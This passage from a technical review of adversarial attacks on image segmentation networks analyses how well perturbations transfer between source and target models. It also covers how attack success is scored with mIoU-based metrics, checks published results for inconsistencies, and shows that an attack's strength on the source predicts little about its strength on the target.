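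A rule against shared encoders still permits pairs of very different difficulty. For example, Song and colleagues compared SegTrans with eight other attacks on two targets, and every source had a different encoder from the target it attacked. Judging by figures that recur in the results grid, the sources used ResNet-50 when the target used ResNet-101, and MobileNet when the target used ResNet-50. Plain PGD, computed on FCN, lowered the first target's score on VOC by 37.93 points and the second's by 23.72. Some of that gap may come from the targets themselves, but a reader who knew only that the encoders differed would have no reason to expect it. An evaluation is easier to interpret if it names every pair and includes at least one target from outside the source's family.

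### Direction

Adversarial images can transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the reverse direction. In tests by He and colleagues, DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 lost 74% of its clean mIoU on PGD images generated from FCN with VGG16, but the loss in the other direction was only 13%. The other attacks they tried in both directions also showed this imbalance. With NI, which builds up momentum from one step to the next, the losses were 79% and 35%.

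He et al. observe that attacks transfer well between networks with skip connections, such as their two DeepLab models, and less well between such networks and FCN with VGG16. Their table supports this only when FCN is the target. Attacks generated on FCN harmed both DeepLab models more than attacks generated on either DeepLab model harmed the other.

FCN was the easiest of the three models to attack with its own gradients, which reduced its mIoU to 3.1%. This suggests that the imbalance is not just a result of FCN being harder to break, although that could explain part of it, since reversing a pair also changes the target. The ResNet sources seem to produce perturbations that work mainly on ResNets. Gu and colleagues similarly propose that perturbations computed on a ResNet quickly become too specific to its residual blocks, which the skip connections bypass, while those computed on FCN with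 VGG16 do not.

However, this imbalance nearly disappeared when Gu and colleagues tested almost the same pair on VOC with the same budget. The losses were 59% from FCN to DeepLabV3 and 62% in reverse. A likely reason is the number of attack steps. He and colleagues took 10 for every source, whereas Gu and colleagues reported the best result for each kind of source, which came after 5 steps for ResNets and 1,000 for VGG16. With steps chosen this way, Gu and colleagues still found a large imbalance between FCN and PSPNet with ResNet-50, with losses of 36% from PSPNet to FCN and 62% in reverse.

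Which of two models is the better source can depend on the dataset. In Song and colleagues' experiments on VOC, attacks from ResNet-50 sources lowered the mIoU of MobileNet targets by 73% relative to clean images, while attacks from MobileNet sources lowered that of ResNet-50 targets by 56%. On Cityscapes the reductions were 71% and 84%, so MobileNet was the better source. But when He and colleagues used PGD on Cityscapes, ResNet-50 was the better source. Attacks from DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 lowered a MobileNet target's mIoU by 45%, compared with 39% in the reverse direction.

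Researchers who test a pair of models in only one direction should therefore not describe the result as transfer "between" them. A full table shows both directions. If there is only room for a few source models, it helps to include at least one that is unlike the others, as Gu and colleagues did with FCN.

### Input size

A model can also be hard to attack with perturbations computed on itself if the image is resized before the model segments it. Gu and colleagues computed perturbations at full size, then used the same network, with the same weights, to segment the images at reduced sizes. The table gives the resulting mIoU in percent. In the last column, the network combined its predictions from several sizes.

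| Model and attack | Half size | Three-quarter size | Full size | Several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50, fixed size | 64.0 | 56.11 | 2.17 | 6.52 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50, varying size | 21.85 | 2.91 | 2.07 | 2.72 |
| FCN, VGG16, fixed size | 50.74 | 10.67 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| FCN, VGG16, varying size | 10.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

At full size, the fixed-size attack reduces PSPNet's mIoU to 2.17%. (Elsewhere, the paper lists 5.09% for the same experiment, perhaps because the number of steps differed.) At half size, the mIoU under attack is 64.0%. Gu and colleagues do not report the clean score at half size, but at full size it is 78.55%, and shrinking an image usually makes segmentation less accurate. The perturbation may therefore have lowered the mIoU by less than the 14.5-point difference between the two scores. By this measure, PSPNet at half size is harder to attack than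 any of the other networks in their VOC table.

Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels and also makes objects smaller relative to the network's filters, which changes how the network processes them. The effect of resizing depends on the source model as well as the amount. At three-quarter size, FCN with VGG16 was much less sensitive to resizing than PSPNet, with an mIoU of 10.67% compared with 56.11%.

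Gu and colleagues thought that differences in scale might also be part of why networks other than the source are hard to attack. Segmentation networks look for objects at several scales, each design in its own way, so a perturbation that works at only one scale could fail on a network that relies on others. They tested this with an attack that resizes the image and its labels by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. In the rows for varying size, these perturbations hold up much better under resizing.

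Adversarial examples made with random resizing also transfer better to other networks. With FCN as the source and 1,000 steps for both the fixed-size and varying-size attacks, varying the size lowered the mIoU on VOC from 31.95% to 9.69% for DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50, and from 41.19% to 23.70% with ResNet-101. This supports the idea that scale accounts for part of the gap between source and target, though random resizing may also help by adding variety. The encoder still matters when the size varies. With PSPNet with ResNet-50 as the source, the varying-size attack left DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 at 2.56% and PSPNet with ResNet-101 at 16.10%.

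Arnab and colleagues reported that perturbations are less effective at scales other than the one they were computed at, and that perturbations computed on networks that process images at several scales transfer better. They also cautioned that resizing images as a defence improves robustness only slightly if the attacker takes the resizing into account.

A description of a pair should therefore include the input size as well as the encoder and head. This matters most for Cityscapes, whose images measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Arnab and colleagues halved both dimensions because some of their models needed too much memory at full size, while He and colleagues tested at full size. A perturbation from the first setting would have to be enlarged before it could be used on a model from the second, and tests that use one size for all models do not show how much of it would survive the resizing.

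### The dispute over whether segmentation attacks transfer

By 2018, three groups had reported that attacks on segmentation models transfer poorly, at least between different networks. In 2021, Gu and colleagues claimed the opposite in the title of their paper. The groups had tested different pairs of source and target models and used different attacks.

The first results came from Xie and colleagues in 2017. They distinguished transfer between networks of one design with different training data, between different designs, and between different tasks. For the first kind, they had two versions of FCN with VGG16, one trained on 9,610 images and the other on 10,582. Perturbations computed with DAG on the first version had very different effects on four other networks, tested on 736 VOC images:

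| Target model | Difference from the source | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG16 | training images | 67.09 | 16.36 |
| DeepLab, VGG16 | head, training images | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| FCN, AlexNet | encoder | 48.04 | 46.21 |
| DeepLab, ResNet-101 | encoder, head, training images | 76.11 | 73.98 |

The perturbations caused a large drop for DeepLab with VGG16, which has the same encoder as the source. They barely affected the two targets with other encoders, even though one of them shares the source's FCN design. Xie and colleagues concluded that perturbations are closely tied to a network's architecture, and treated the large drop as an exception to the weak transfer between designs. In light of the later tables, the drop is consistent with transfer between models that share an encoder. The difference in training images can't explain the gap between the two DeepLab targets,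 because their results were nearly the same as before (46.33% and 73.76%) when the source was the other version of FCN, trained on a set of the same size as DeepLab's.

In experiments across tasks, perturbations did far more damage when the source shared the target's encoder than when it shared only the target's task. The target, FCN with VGG16, had an mIoU of 54.87% before the attack. Perturbations from an object detector with a VGG16 encoder lowered this to 43.06%, even though a detector draws boxes around objects instead of labeling pixels. Perturbations from FCN with AlexNet, a segmentation network of the same design but with a different encoder, lowered it only to 54.08%.

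The encoder doesn't fully explain how well an attack transfers. Xie and colleagues' attack, DAG, reduced the clean mIoU of DeepLab with ResNet-101 by less than 3%. Gu and colleagues used a similar pair, with FCN with VGG16 as the source and DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 as the target, and the loss was 49% with a fixed size and 71% with varying sizes. The attacks differ more than the models here. DAG makes tiny perturbations because it stops once the source model labels no pixel correctly. It typically changed a pixel's colour by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step of an 8-bit value. Gu and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.03.

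He and colleagues ran DAG and PGD on the same models with the same budget and 10 steps each. When the source was FCN with VGG16 and the target was DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, DAG reduced the target's mIoU by 29% of its clean value and PGD by 62%. The choice of attack therefore made a large difference for the same pair. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAG, which normally runs for many more steps.

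Arnab and colleagues stated that iterative attacks tend not to transfer to other models, and are therefore less useful against black-box targets than single-step attacks. Earlier work on classification supported this claim, but in segmentation, whether it holds depends on the pair of source and target models. He and colleagues report VOC results for both FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which is iterative. From DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 to FCN, FGSM reduced the target's performance by 29% and PGD by 13%, consistent with the claim. In the opposite direction, FGSM reduced it by 49% and PGD by 74%, contrary to the claim. PGD also did better than FGSM from one ResNet to the other.

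Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result about transfer between models in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*. They trained three copies of the dilated residual network DRN-D-22, which differed only in their initial weights, and used one as the source. The targeted attacks aimed to make the source label the pixels of a street scene so that the output formed a chosen picture, Hello Kitty. At least 96% of pixels on the source received the intended class, but hardly any of the picture appeared on the other two copies. They reached the same conclusion in tests with two other architectures and a second driving dataset.

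Xie and colleagues also used DAG but had found strong transfer within one design. The results seem to conflict because the two groups measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted any loss of mIoU as damage, while Xiao and colleagues compared the target's output with the cat. If the target had labelled every road as building and every car as sky, the attack would have counted as highly effective by the first measure and as a failure by the second. Targeted attacks also transferred less well than untargeted ones in Cai and colleagues' results for EBAD without queries.

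Xiao and colleagues also trained classifiers with the same architectures and found that targeted attacks transferred well between them. They inferred that the nature of segmentation caused the poor transfer between segmentation models. This control rules out the architecture as the cause, but the two tasks were not equally hard. A targeted attack on a classifier has to produce only one chosen label for the whole image, while the attack on segmentation has to produce a pattern of labels, each in the right place. The classifiers also worked on small images of digits and objects, while the segmentation models worked on large, detailed street scenes.

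The initial weights may also affect how well attacks transfer. FCN builds on an existing image classifier, so Xie and colleagues' two versions probably started from the same VGG16 weights, although the paper does not say so. Xiao and colleagues deliberately started each copy from different weights. If common starting weights account for a large part of the advantage of a shared encoder, even untargeted perturbations should transfer less well between copies that started from different weights. Neither group tested this. A test would use an untargeted attack on several networks of one design, and compare transfer between networks with separately pretrained encoders to transfer between networks that share pretrained weights.

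Gu and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to the attacks, and their results support this for untargeted attacks between common convolutional networks, although "easy to transfer" describes some of their pairs much better than others. With varying sizes on VOC, adversarial images made on PSPNet with ResNet-50 left DeepLabV3 at 2.56% when it used the same encoder and at 18.57% when it used ResNet-101. Their results do not contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks do not transfer from one network to another, because they did not test targeted attacks.

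## How success is scored

Researchers must condense thousands of changed pixels into one number to score an attack on a segmentation model, and their methods differ. Papers have derived three different scores from mIoU alone, two of which are called "success rate".

### Attacked mIoU, absolute drop and relative drop

Let m_clean be the target's mIoU on the original images and m_adv its mIoU on the perturbed copies. The three scores are

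$$\text{attacked mIoU} = m_{adv}, \qquad \text{absolute drop} = m_{clean} - m_{adv}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = 1 - \frac{m_{adv}}{m_{clean}}$$

Gu et al. and Park et al. report the attacked mIoU, with the clean mIoU in a separate row. Song et al. report the absolute drop in mIoU and call it the attack success rate. He et al. report the attacked mIoU and the relative drop in mIoU, which they call the success rate.

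The choice of score can reverse the ranking of target models. The table gives results from Park and colleagues for plain PGD on VOC, with a ResNet-50 PSPNet as the source model. The drops are calculated from their clean and attacked scores.

| Target model | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG16 | 59.80 | 45.70 | 14.10 | 23.6% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 78.39 | 54.73 | 23.66 | 30.2% |
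| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 82.88 | 59.41 | 23.47 | 28.3% |

FCN looks the most damaged by attacked mIoU because it has the lowest value, but it was already more than 18 points behind the other two models before the attack. It is the least damaged according to both other scores.

Absolute and relative drops can also rank models differently. RP-PGD, another attack in the same comparison, lowers PSPNet with ResNet-101 by 14.59 points (18.6% of its clean score) and FCN by 12.95 points (21.7%).

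The absolute drop in mIoU can't exceed the clean mIoU, because mIoU can't fall below zero. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, FCN with MobileNet has a clean mIoU of 52.98% on VOC, so no attack can lower it by more than 52.98 points. The white-box attack lowers it by 52.38. PSPNet with ResNet-101 starts at 77.97% and loses 77.16 points to an attack computed on DeepLabV1 with the same encoder. Both networks end up below 1%, with relative drops of 98.9% and 99.0%, but their "success rates" differ by almost 25 points.

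The relative drop removes this ceiling. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) uses the ratio of attacked to clean mIoU, which is one minus the relative drop, on the grounds that models with different clean scores can't reasonably be compared by absolute performance. A weakness of this ratio is that it treats a fall from 80% to 40% the same as a fall from 10% to 5%. Both are relative drops of 50%, although the second network was nearly useless before the attack.

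For a single target, all three scores rank attacks in the same order, because the clean mIoU is the same for every attack. The rankings can differ only in comparisons between targets or averages over them.

Different units also make results hard to compare between papers. He and colleagues report a success rate of 71.3% on VOC for the attack NI, from FCN with VGG16 to DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101. This figure is the drop in mIoU relative to the target's clean mIoU. Song and colleagues report 62.60% for SegTrans against a network of the same design, from FCN with ResNet-50, but their figure is the absolute drop in percentage points. Their target had a clean mIoU of 75.62%, so the relative drop was 82.8%, which is larger than NI's. The sources differ, so even the converted figures don't show which attack is better.

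### Checking the reported rates

Song and colleagues claim a success rate "of over 50% across 288 different experimental settings". Read literally, this means that the target lost more than 50 points in all 288 combinations of source, target and dataset. Their own results grid contradicts this:

| Source and target | Pairs | Absolute drop above 50 points | Relative drop above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
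| Same model (white-box) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Different models, same encoder | 72 | 67 | 72 |
| Different encoders | 192 | 69 | 179 |
| All | 288 | 160 | 275 |

The smallest drop is 24.95 points, from DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet to DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 on VOC. Perhaps the claim refers to the average drop, which is 50.3 points over all 288 pairs but 49.4 without the 24 white-box results. The claim is closest to true for the relative drop, which exceeds 50% in all but 13 pairs, all of them on VOC with a MobileNet encoder in the source model.

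A reader can only make this conversion because the grid also contains the clean scores. He and colleagues don't print theirs, but their two scores together determine it:

$$m_{clean} = \frac{m_{adv}}{1 - \text{relative drop}}$$

Each target has one clean score, so the results of every attack on it should imply the same clean score. For DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 on VOC, the results of seven of the eight attacks computed on DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 imply a clean mIoU of 77.9%. The eighth attack, IAA, modifies the structure of the source network before computing the perturbation. Its attacked mIoU of 53.79% and success rate of 13.02% imply a clean mIoU of only 61.8%. If the clean mIoU was 77.9%, the success rate should have been 31.0%.

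The correction changes IAA's rank. By the printed success rates, it is the weakest of the eight attacks on this target. By attacked mIoU, it beats both SegPGD and DAG. Since the two scores must rank attacks on one target identically, at least one number is wrong or comes from a different evaluation. Several other entries for VOC have the same problem:

| Attack | Source | Target | Attacked mIoU | Printed relative drop | Recalculated |
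|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAA | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 53.79 | 13.0% | 31.0% |
| IAA | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | same model | 13.15 | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| IAA | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 45.97 | 34.8% | 38.9% |
| TI | FCN, VGG16 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 22.72 | 63.8% | 69.8% |
| NI, DI and TI combined | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | FCN, VGG16 | 31.00 | 46.6% | 52.4% |

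If the attacked mIoU values are correct, each of these errors makes the attack look weaker than it was, including the combined attack that He and colleagues propose. For IAA on ResNet-101, both entries imply nearly the same clean score, about 62%, which suggests a separate evaluation rather than a misprint. He and colleagues attribute IAA's poor results to an "implementation gap" but don't mention a different clean score.

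Errors of this kind are easier to spot when a paper prints both the clean and the attacked mIoU, as Park and colleagues do. In one place, their Cityscapes tables list a clean mIoU of 65.90% for DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 and 65.65% for PSPNet with ResNet-101. In another, the two values are swapped. The difference of 0.25 percentage points hardly affects any relative drop. Another entry lists an attacked mIoU of 490.6%, which is presumably 49.06%.

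### Scores for targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label t(u) for every pixel u in some region Ω. The usual score is the share of those pixels to which the target model assigns the chosen label:

$$\text{targeted success} = \frac{|\{u \in \Omega : \hat{y}(x^{adv}, u) = t(u)\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

Here ŷ is the model's predicted label. The score depends heavily on which pixels belong to Ω. Suppose the attacker wants the whole image labelled as road, and the model already labels 40% of it as road. If Ω is the whole image, the attack scores 40% before the attacker changes anything. Xiao and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their transfer tests by leaving out pixels whose true label was already the label the attacker wanted.

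They also left out the 13 classes with the lowest IoU, because the networks segmented some classes poorly even without an attack. Their datasets have 19 classes, so they based their conclusion that attacks barely transfer on the mIoU of only six. Leaving out weak classes reduces noise, but it also removes any evidence about whether the attack transfers on them.

Some researchers also use mIoU for targeted attacks, but compare the output with the attacker's labels instead of the true ones, so a high mIoU means the attack worked. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024), which studies attacks that place a visible patch in the image, does this for its two targeted settings. For its untargeted setting, it compares the output with the true labels, so a high mIoU means the attack failed. Its pixel accuracy excludes the area under the patch,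 where the attacker has replaced the image.

A third reference is the model's own prediction on the clean image. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) studies attacks that alter one part of an image to change the labels in another. It counts an untargeted attack as successful at a pixel if the attack changes the model's label there. With this reference, the clean score is always 100%, so the absolute and relative drops are equal and the model's ordinary mistakes don't affect the result. However, an attack that corrects a mistake counts as a success.

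The same work scores the positions that the attacker wants to change separately from those that should stay the same. A success rate for the first group alone can't distinguish an attack that only relabels one car as road from one that also corrupts the labels in the rest of the scene.

### Rare classes and small objects

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label, gives every pixel the same weight, while mIoU gives every class the same weight. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, worked out what this means for an attacker. For class s, let TP_s be the number of pixels correctly assigned to it, FP_s the number wrongly assigned to it, FN_s the number of its pixels that the model missed, and N_s = TP_s + FN_s the number that truly belong to it. Then

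$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s} \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

where K is the number of classes. On the right-hand side, each correct pixel of class s contributes 1/(K·N_s). If bicycles cover a hundredth of the area that roads do, a bicycle pixel counts a hundred times as much as a road pixel. An attacker who wants to lower mIoU should therefore concentrate on rare classes.

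Croce and colleagues tested this with two versions of the same attack, one of which weights each pixel by 1/N_s. They took the class sizes from the training set to avoid using information from the test images. The table shows white-box results on VOC, with a budget of 8/255, for a UPerNet model they had trained to resist attacks.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 75.9% |
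| Unweighted | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Weighted by class | 77.4% | 38.4% |
| Ensemble of their attacks | 71.7% | 34.6% |

The weighted attack mislabels fewer pixels but lowers mIoU further, so which attack is better depends on the score. The choice of score also affects how robust the model appears. Under the ensemble, the model loses 23% of its clean accuracy but 54% of its clean mIoU.

Damage to small objects can have little effect even on mIoU. Evaluators usually pool the pixel counts of all images, so a large car counts more than a small one. Suppose a dataset has two images, one with a car of 10,000 pixels and the other with a car of 100. An attack erases the small car and leaves the large one intact. The dataset-level IoU for cars is 10,000/10,100, or 99.0%. Averaging the two images' IoUs gives 50%.

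Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found this bias in practice in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, which re-evaluated models trained to resist attacks. Two of these, from Croce and colleagues, had the highest pixel accuracy under attack of all the models examined, but they were also vulnerable when scored by average per-image mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues concluded that the models protect large objects at the expense of small ones.

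The per-image average can also be the more lenient score. One of their PSPNet models, trained on VOC with adversarial images only, had a dataset-level mIoU of 5.37% under attack but a per-image mIoU of 11.35%. The background class is probably the reason. Many VOC photographs contain only one or two kinds of object, so background makes up a half or a third of the per-image score for those photographs, but only one twenty-first of the dataset-level score. The model's pixel accuracy under attack was 39.25% with background pixels included and 8.15% without them.

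Some evaluators ignore background pixels when they score an attack. Croce and colleagues object that an attacker can't realistically restrict the perturbation to the non-background pixels, and that a robust model has to label every pixel correctly, including the background. There is a case for reporting scores both with and without the background, since a model can mislabel every object in an image with a large background and still get most pixels right.

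Papers on transfer seldom make clear how they average IoU. Song and colleagues give a formula for the IoU "for each sample" and describe mIoU as an average over classes and samples, which sounds like a per-image score. He and colleagues call their measure mean IoU without specifying the average. Two papers could therefore report different values for identical predictions. A histogram of per-image scores, like the one Halmosi and colleagues provide, would show whether an attack lowers every score a little or lowers some severely and leaves the rest unchanged.

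### Share of images below a threshold

Another way to score an attack is to set a threshold τ and count the images whose IoU falls below it:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{IoU}_i^{adv} < \tau\right]$$

N is the number of images, or the number of masks for promptable models, which return a mask for each prompt. This score resembles the success rate in classification, where an attack either fools the model on an image or doesn't. It is useful when an application has a clear minimum for mask quality, such as a robot that can't grasp an object unless its mask is at least half right.

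A success rate based on an IoU threshold counts near misses as complete failures. Suppose every image has a clean IoU of 80% and the threshold is 50%. One attack lowers all of them to 51%, and a second lowers half of them to 49% and leaves the rest unchanged. The first attack scores 0% and the second 50%, although the first lowers the average IoU more, to 51% rather than 64.5%. Images that were below the threshold before the attack also count as successes unless the evaluator removes them. Plotting F(τ) over many thresholds, for both clean and attacked images, avoids both problems.

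A related method fixes the amount of damage and measures how large a perturbation is needed to cause it. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) plots the share of images that need a perturbation larger than a given size before the model mislabels 90% of their pixels. A single plot therefore shows the result for every perturbation budget. It doesn't distinguish an attack that can mislabel 85% of an image from one that can't change anything, since neither reaches 90%.

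### Averages over several targets

Most papers test several targets, and an average over them can describe none of them. On Cityscapes, Park and colleagues used PSPNet with ResNet-50 to attack four targets with FSPGD:

| Target model | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 65.65 | 5.12 | 92.2% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 67.16 | 3.29 | 95.1% |
| SegFormer, MiT-B0 | 60.58 | 41.30 | 31.8% |
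| Mask2Former, Swin-S | 68.24 | 47.30 | 30.7% |

The mean relative drop is 62.5%, but each target's drop is either at most 32% or at least 92%. The mean depends mostly on how many of the targets are ResNets. Replacing SegFormer with another ResNet would probably have raised it to nearly 80% without any change to the attack.

The weakest result, here the 30.7% for Mask2Former, is more informative when the claim is that an attack works on unknown networks. However, adding targets can only lower this figure, so attacks tested on many networks look worse than attacks tested on few. Someone defending a system instead needs the strongest result on that system.

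Averaging over targets can also make the scores disagree again about which attack is stronger. On VOC, with PSPNet-ResNet-50 as the source, the three targets have a mean mIoU of 55.66% under CosPGD (a variant of PGD that weights pixels by how well the prediction matches the label) and 55.93% under DAG, so CosPGD is slightly stronger by this measure. DAG is stronger by mean relative drop, with 25.0% against 24.4%, because it does most of its damage to FCN, where each point lost is a larger share of the low clean score.

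An average over a whole results grid may also include the source model. He and colleagues plot the range of attacked mIoU for each attack on Cityscapes over three models, one of which is the source. The low end of such a range will usually be a white-box result. The gap between two attacks can vary as much as the gap between targets. Song and colleagues report that SegTrans beats EBAD by 8.55% on average over 12 comparisons. This figure is in points of mIoU, and the individual differences range from 2.86 to 17.48.

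### Uncertainty

Attack papers usually report mIoU to two decimal places without a confidence interval. Park and colleagues, for example, report that PSPNet with ResNet-101 scores 54.73% under PGD and 54.10% under SegPGD, but readers can't tell whether that difference would hold on a different set of test images.

An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in the mIoU difference between two attacks by bootstrapping. The evaluator draws 1,449 images at random with replacement from the 1,449 validation images of VOC, so some repeat and others are left out, and recalculates the mIoU under both attacks on that draw. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. This requires no new attacks, only the pixel counts for each image and class. Some images are difficult under any attack, and using the same draw for both attacks cancels out that variation. Rare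 classes tend to widen the interval, since their IoU depends heavily on whether the draw includes the few images that contain them.

Randomness in the attack, such as PGD's starting point or SegTrans's masks, is a separate source of error. Song and colleagues repeated SegTrans with different random seeds on VOC and found a small standard error. The standard error measures how precisely the runs estimate their mean, and it shrinks as runs are added. The standard deviation would show how much individual runs vary. As a baseline, they also tested random Gaussian noise, which lowered mIoU by 2.53 points, so a drop of two or three points under an attack may have little to do with the source model.

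Neither procedure accounts for the choice of target. Resampling the Cityscapes images might give a narrow interval around FSPGD's 62.5% average, but the next network could still lose 30% or 95%. Three or four targets, two of which share an encoder, provide too little variety to estimate an interval for networks in general, so listing each target's result separately is more informative.

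## Why a result on the source model does not predict the target

After most attacks, the source model segments almost nothing correctly, so the attacks are hard to tell apart by their source scores. Their scores on a target model can differ by 50 points of mIoU, and the best attack on the source may be the worst on the target.

### Nine attacks from one source

Park and colleagues ran nine attacks on VOC, using PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone as the source model. Each attack had a budget of 8/255 and ran for 20 steps. The table gives the mIoU in percent, with the strongest attack on the source at the top.

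| Attack | Source | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | FCN, VGG16 | Rank on source | Rank on PSPNet, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.22 | 78.39 | 82.88 | 59.80 | | |
| RP-PGD | 0.38 | 63.80 | 69.96 | 46.85 | 1 | 8 |
| CosPGD | 1.84 | 56.63 | 64.37 | 45.99 | 2 | 6 |
| FSPGD | 3.39 | 22.24 | 16.84 | 19.75 | 3 | 1 |
| SegPGD | 5.41 | 54.10 | 58.95 | 45.43 | 4 | 4 |
| DI-FGSM | 6.41 | 32.00 | 35.25 | 37.34 | 5 | 2 |
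| NI-FGSM | 7.71 | 33.49 | 38.52 | 32.94 | 6 | 3 |
| PGD | 7.72 | 54.73 | 59.41 | 45.70 | 7 | 5 |
| TI-FGSM | 18.28 | 64.50 | 69.60 | 36.80 | 8 | 9 |
| DAG | 65.82 | 62.67 | 66.22 | 38.91 | 9 | 7 |

RP-PGD removes nearly all of the source model's segmentation accuracy, but it lowers the mIoU of DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 only from 82.88% to 69.96%. It has the smallest effect of any attack in the table on both that target and FCN. The source model's mIoU is about nine times as high under FSPGD as under RP-PGD, yet FSPGD reduces DeepLabV3 to 16.84%.

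Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n attacks, and d the difference between an attack's two ranks, the last two columns give

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 96}{9 \times 80} = 0.20$$

The nine attacks form 36 pairs. In 21 of them, the attack that is stronger on the source model is also stronger on PSPNet with ResNet-101. Guessing would be right for 18 pairs on average.

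Nine attacks are too few for a precise estimate. The correlation would have to reach about 0.7 before a standard test could distinguish it from chance, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The correlation also depends on the choice of attacks, and falls to 0.07 without DAG, which hardly works even on the source. For the other two targets, it is 0.08 (DeepLabV3) and −0.38 (FCN). Park and colleagues also used three other networks as the source, and for those the correlation with the target that has the same head is between 0.13 and 0.35.

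Results on the source model fail to predict the target partly because mIoU can't fall below zero. On Cityscapes, eight of the nine attacks reduce the same source model's mIoU to between 0.05% and 1.92%, which leaves almost no room for differences between them. On the target, PSPNet with ResNet-101, mIoU under the same eight attacks ranges from 5.12% to 28.39%.

### Results from other groups

Park and colleagues designed FSPGD and chose its default settings for good transfer, so its first-place ranking needs independent confirmation. The correlation between source and target results is weak even without FSPGD, at 0.14.

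Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, provide a partial check. They tested neither FSPGD nor RP-PGD in their Cityscapes comparison, but they did test SegPGD, CosPGD and eight attacks that transform the image at random before each step. With DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 as the source, the rank correlation between source and target over the ten attacks is:

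| Target model | Encoder | Rank correlation with the source |
|---|---|---|
| FPN | ResNet-50, same as the source | 0.50 |
| DeepLabV3+ | ResNet-101 | 0.18 |
| SegFormer | MiT-B2, a Transformer | −0.04 |

The ranking of attacks on the source moderately predicts their ranking on a target with the same encoder, but does not predict their ranking on SegFormer. CosPGD is the strongest of the ten attacks on the source, lowering its score to 0.06%, but the weakest on SegFormer, which still scores 54.85%. BSR is the weakest on the source, which still scores 38.62%, but it lowers SegFormer's score to 45.35%, further than CosPGD does. Liang and Pun were also testing a method of their own, and four of the ten attacks are modified versions of four others, so these results are weaker evidence than ten unrelated attacks would provide.

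Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, used the same source and one of the same targets as Park and colleagues, also on VOC. The source's mIoU was 4.60% under PGD and 2.09% under SegPGD, but the mIoU of the target, PSPNet with ResNet-101, was almost the same under both (36.91% and 36.76%). MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the steps, was slightly weaker than PGD on the source (5.46%) but much stronger on the target (29.71%).

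An attack that is stronger on the source model does not consistently transfer worse. In Park and colleagues' VOC results, CosPGD transfers worse than PGD for 8 of 12 pairs of models, but in Song and colleagues' comparison of the same attacks, it transfers better in 10 of 12 settings. Which attack transfers better seems to depend on the models and on details of the implementation.

The same attack can give different results on the target when different groups run it. Park and colleagues and Jia and colleagues each ran PGD with 20 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, using PSPNet with ResNet-50 as the source and PSPNet with ResNet-101 as the target. Park and colleagues reported 7.72% on the source and 54.73% on the target, while Jia and colleagues reported 4.60% and 36.91%. The results differ by about 3 points on the source and almost 18 on the target.

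### What the source's loss leaves out

A short calculation shows why the two scores can come apart. Let g be the gradient of the source's loss with respect to the image, and h the gradient of the target's loss. After a small gradient-sign step of size α on the source, the two losses change by approximately

$$\Delta L_{source} \approx \alpha \sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \Delta L_{target} \approx \alpha \sum_i h_i \, \text{sign}(g_i)$$

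Every term in the first sum is positive or zero, so the source's loss goes up. A term in the second sum is positive only where the two gradients have the same sign. Suppose all values of h have the same magnitude and the signs agree for 55% of them. The target's loss then rises by only 10% (55% minus 45%) of what a step of the same size would achieve if it followed h. The attacker can compute only the first sum, and a method that raises it more does not necessarily change how often the signs agree.

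Three of the attacks in Park and colleagues' comparison are designed to do well on the source. SegPGD deals with a weakness of plain PGD, in which pixels that the model already mislabels continue to influence the gradient and take effort away from the rest. As Jia and colleagues describe it, SegPGD splits the pixels into those that the source still labels correctly (P_T) and those that it mislabels (P_F), and weights their losses differently:

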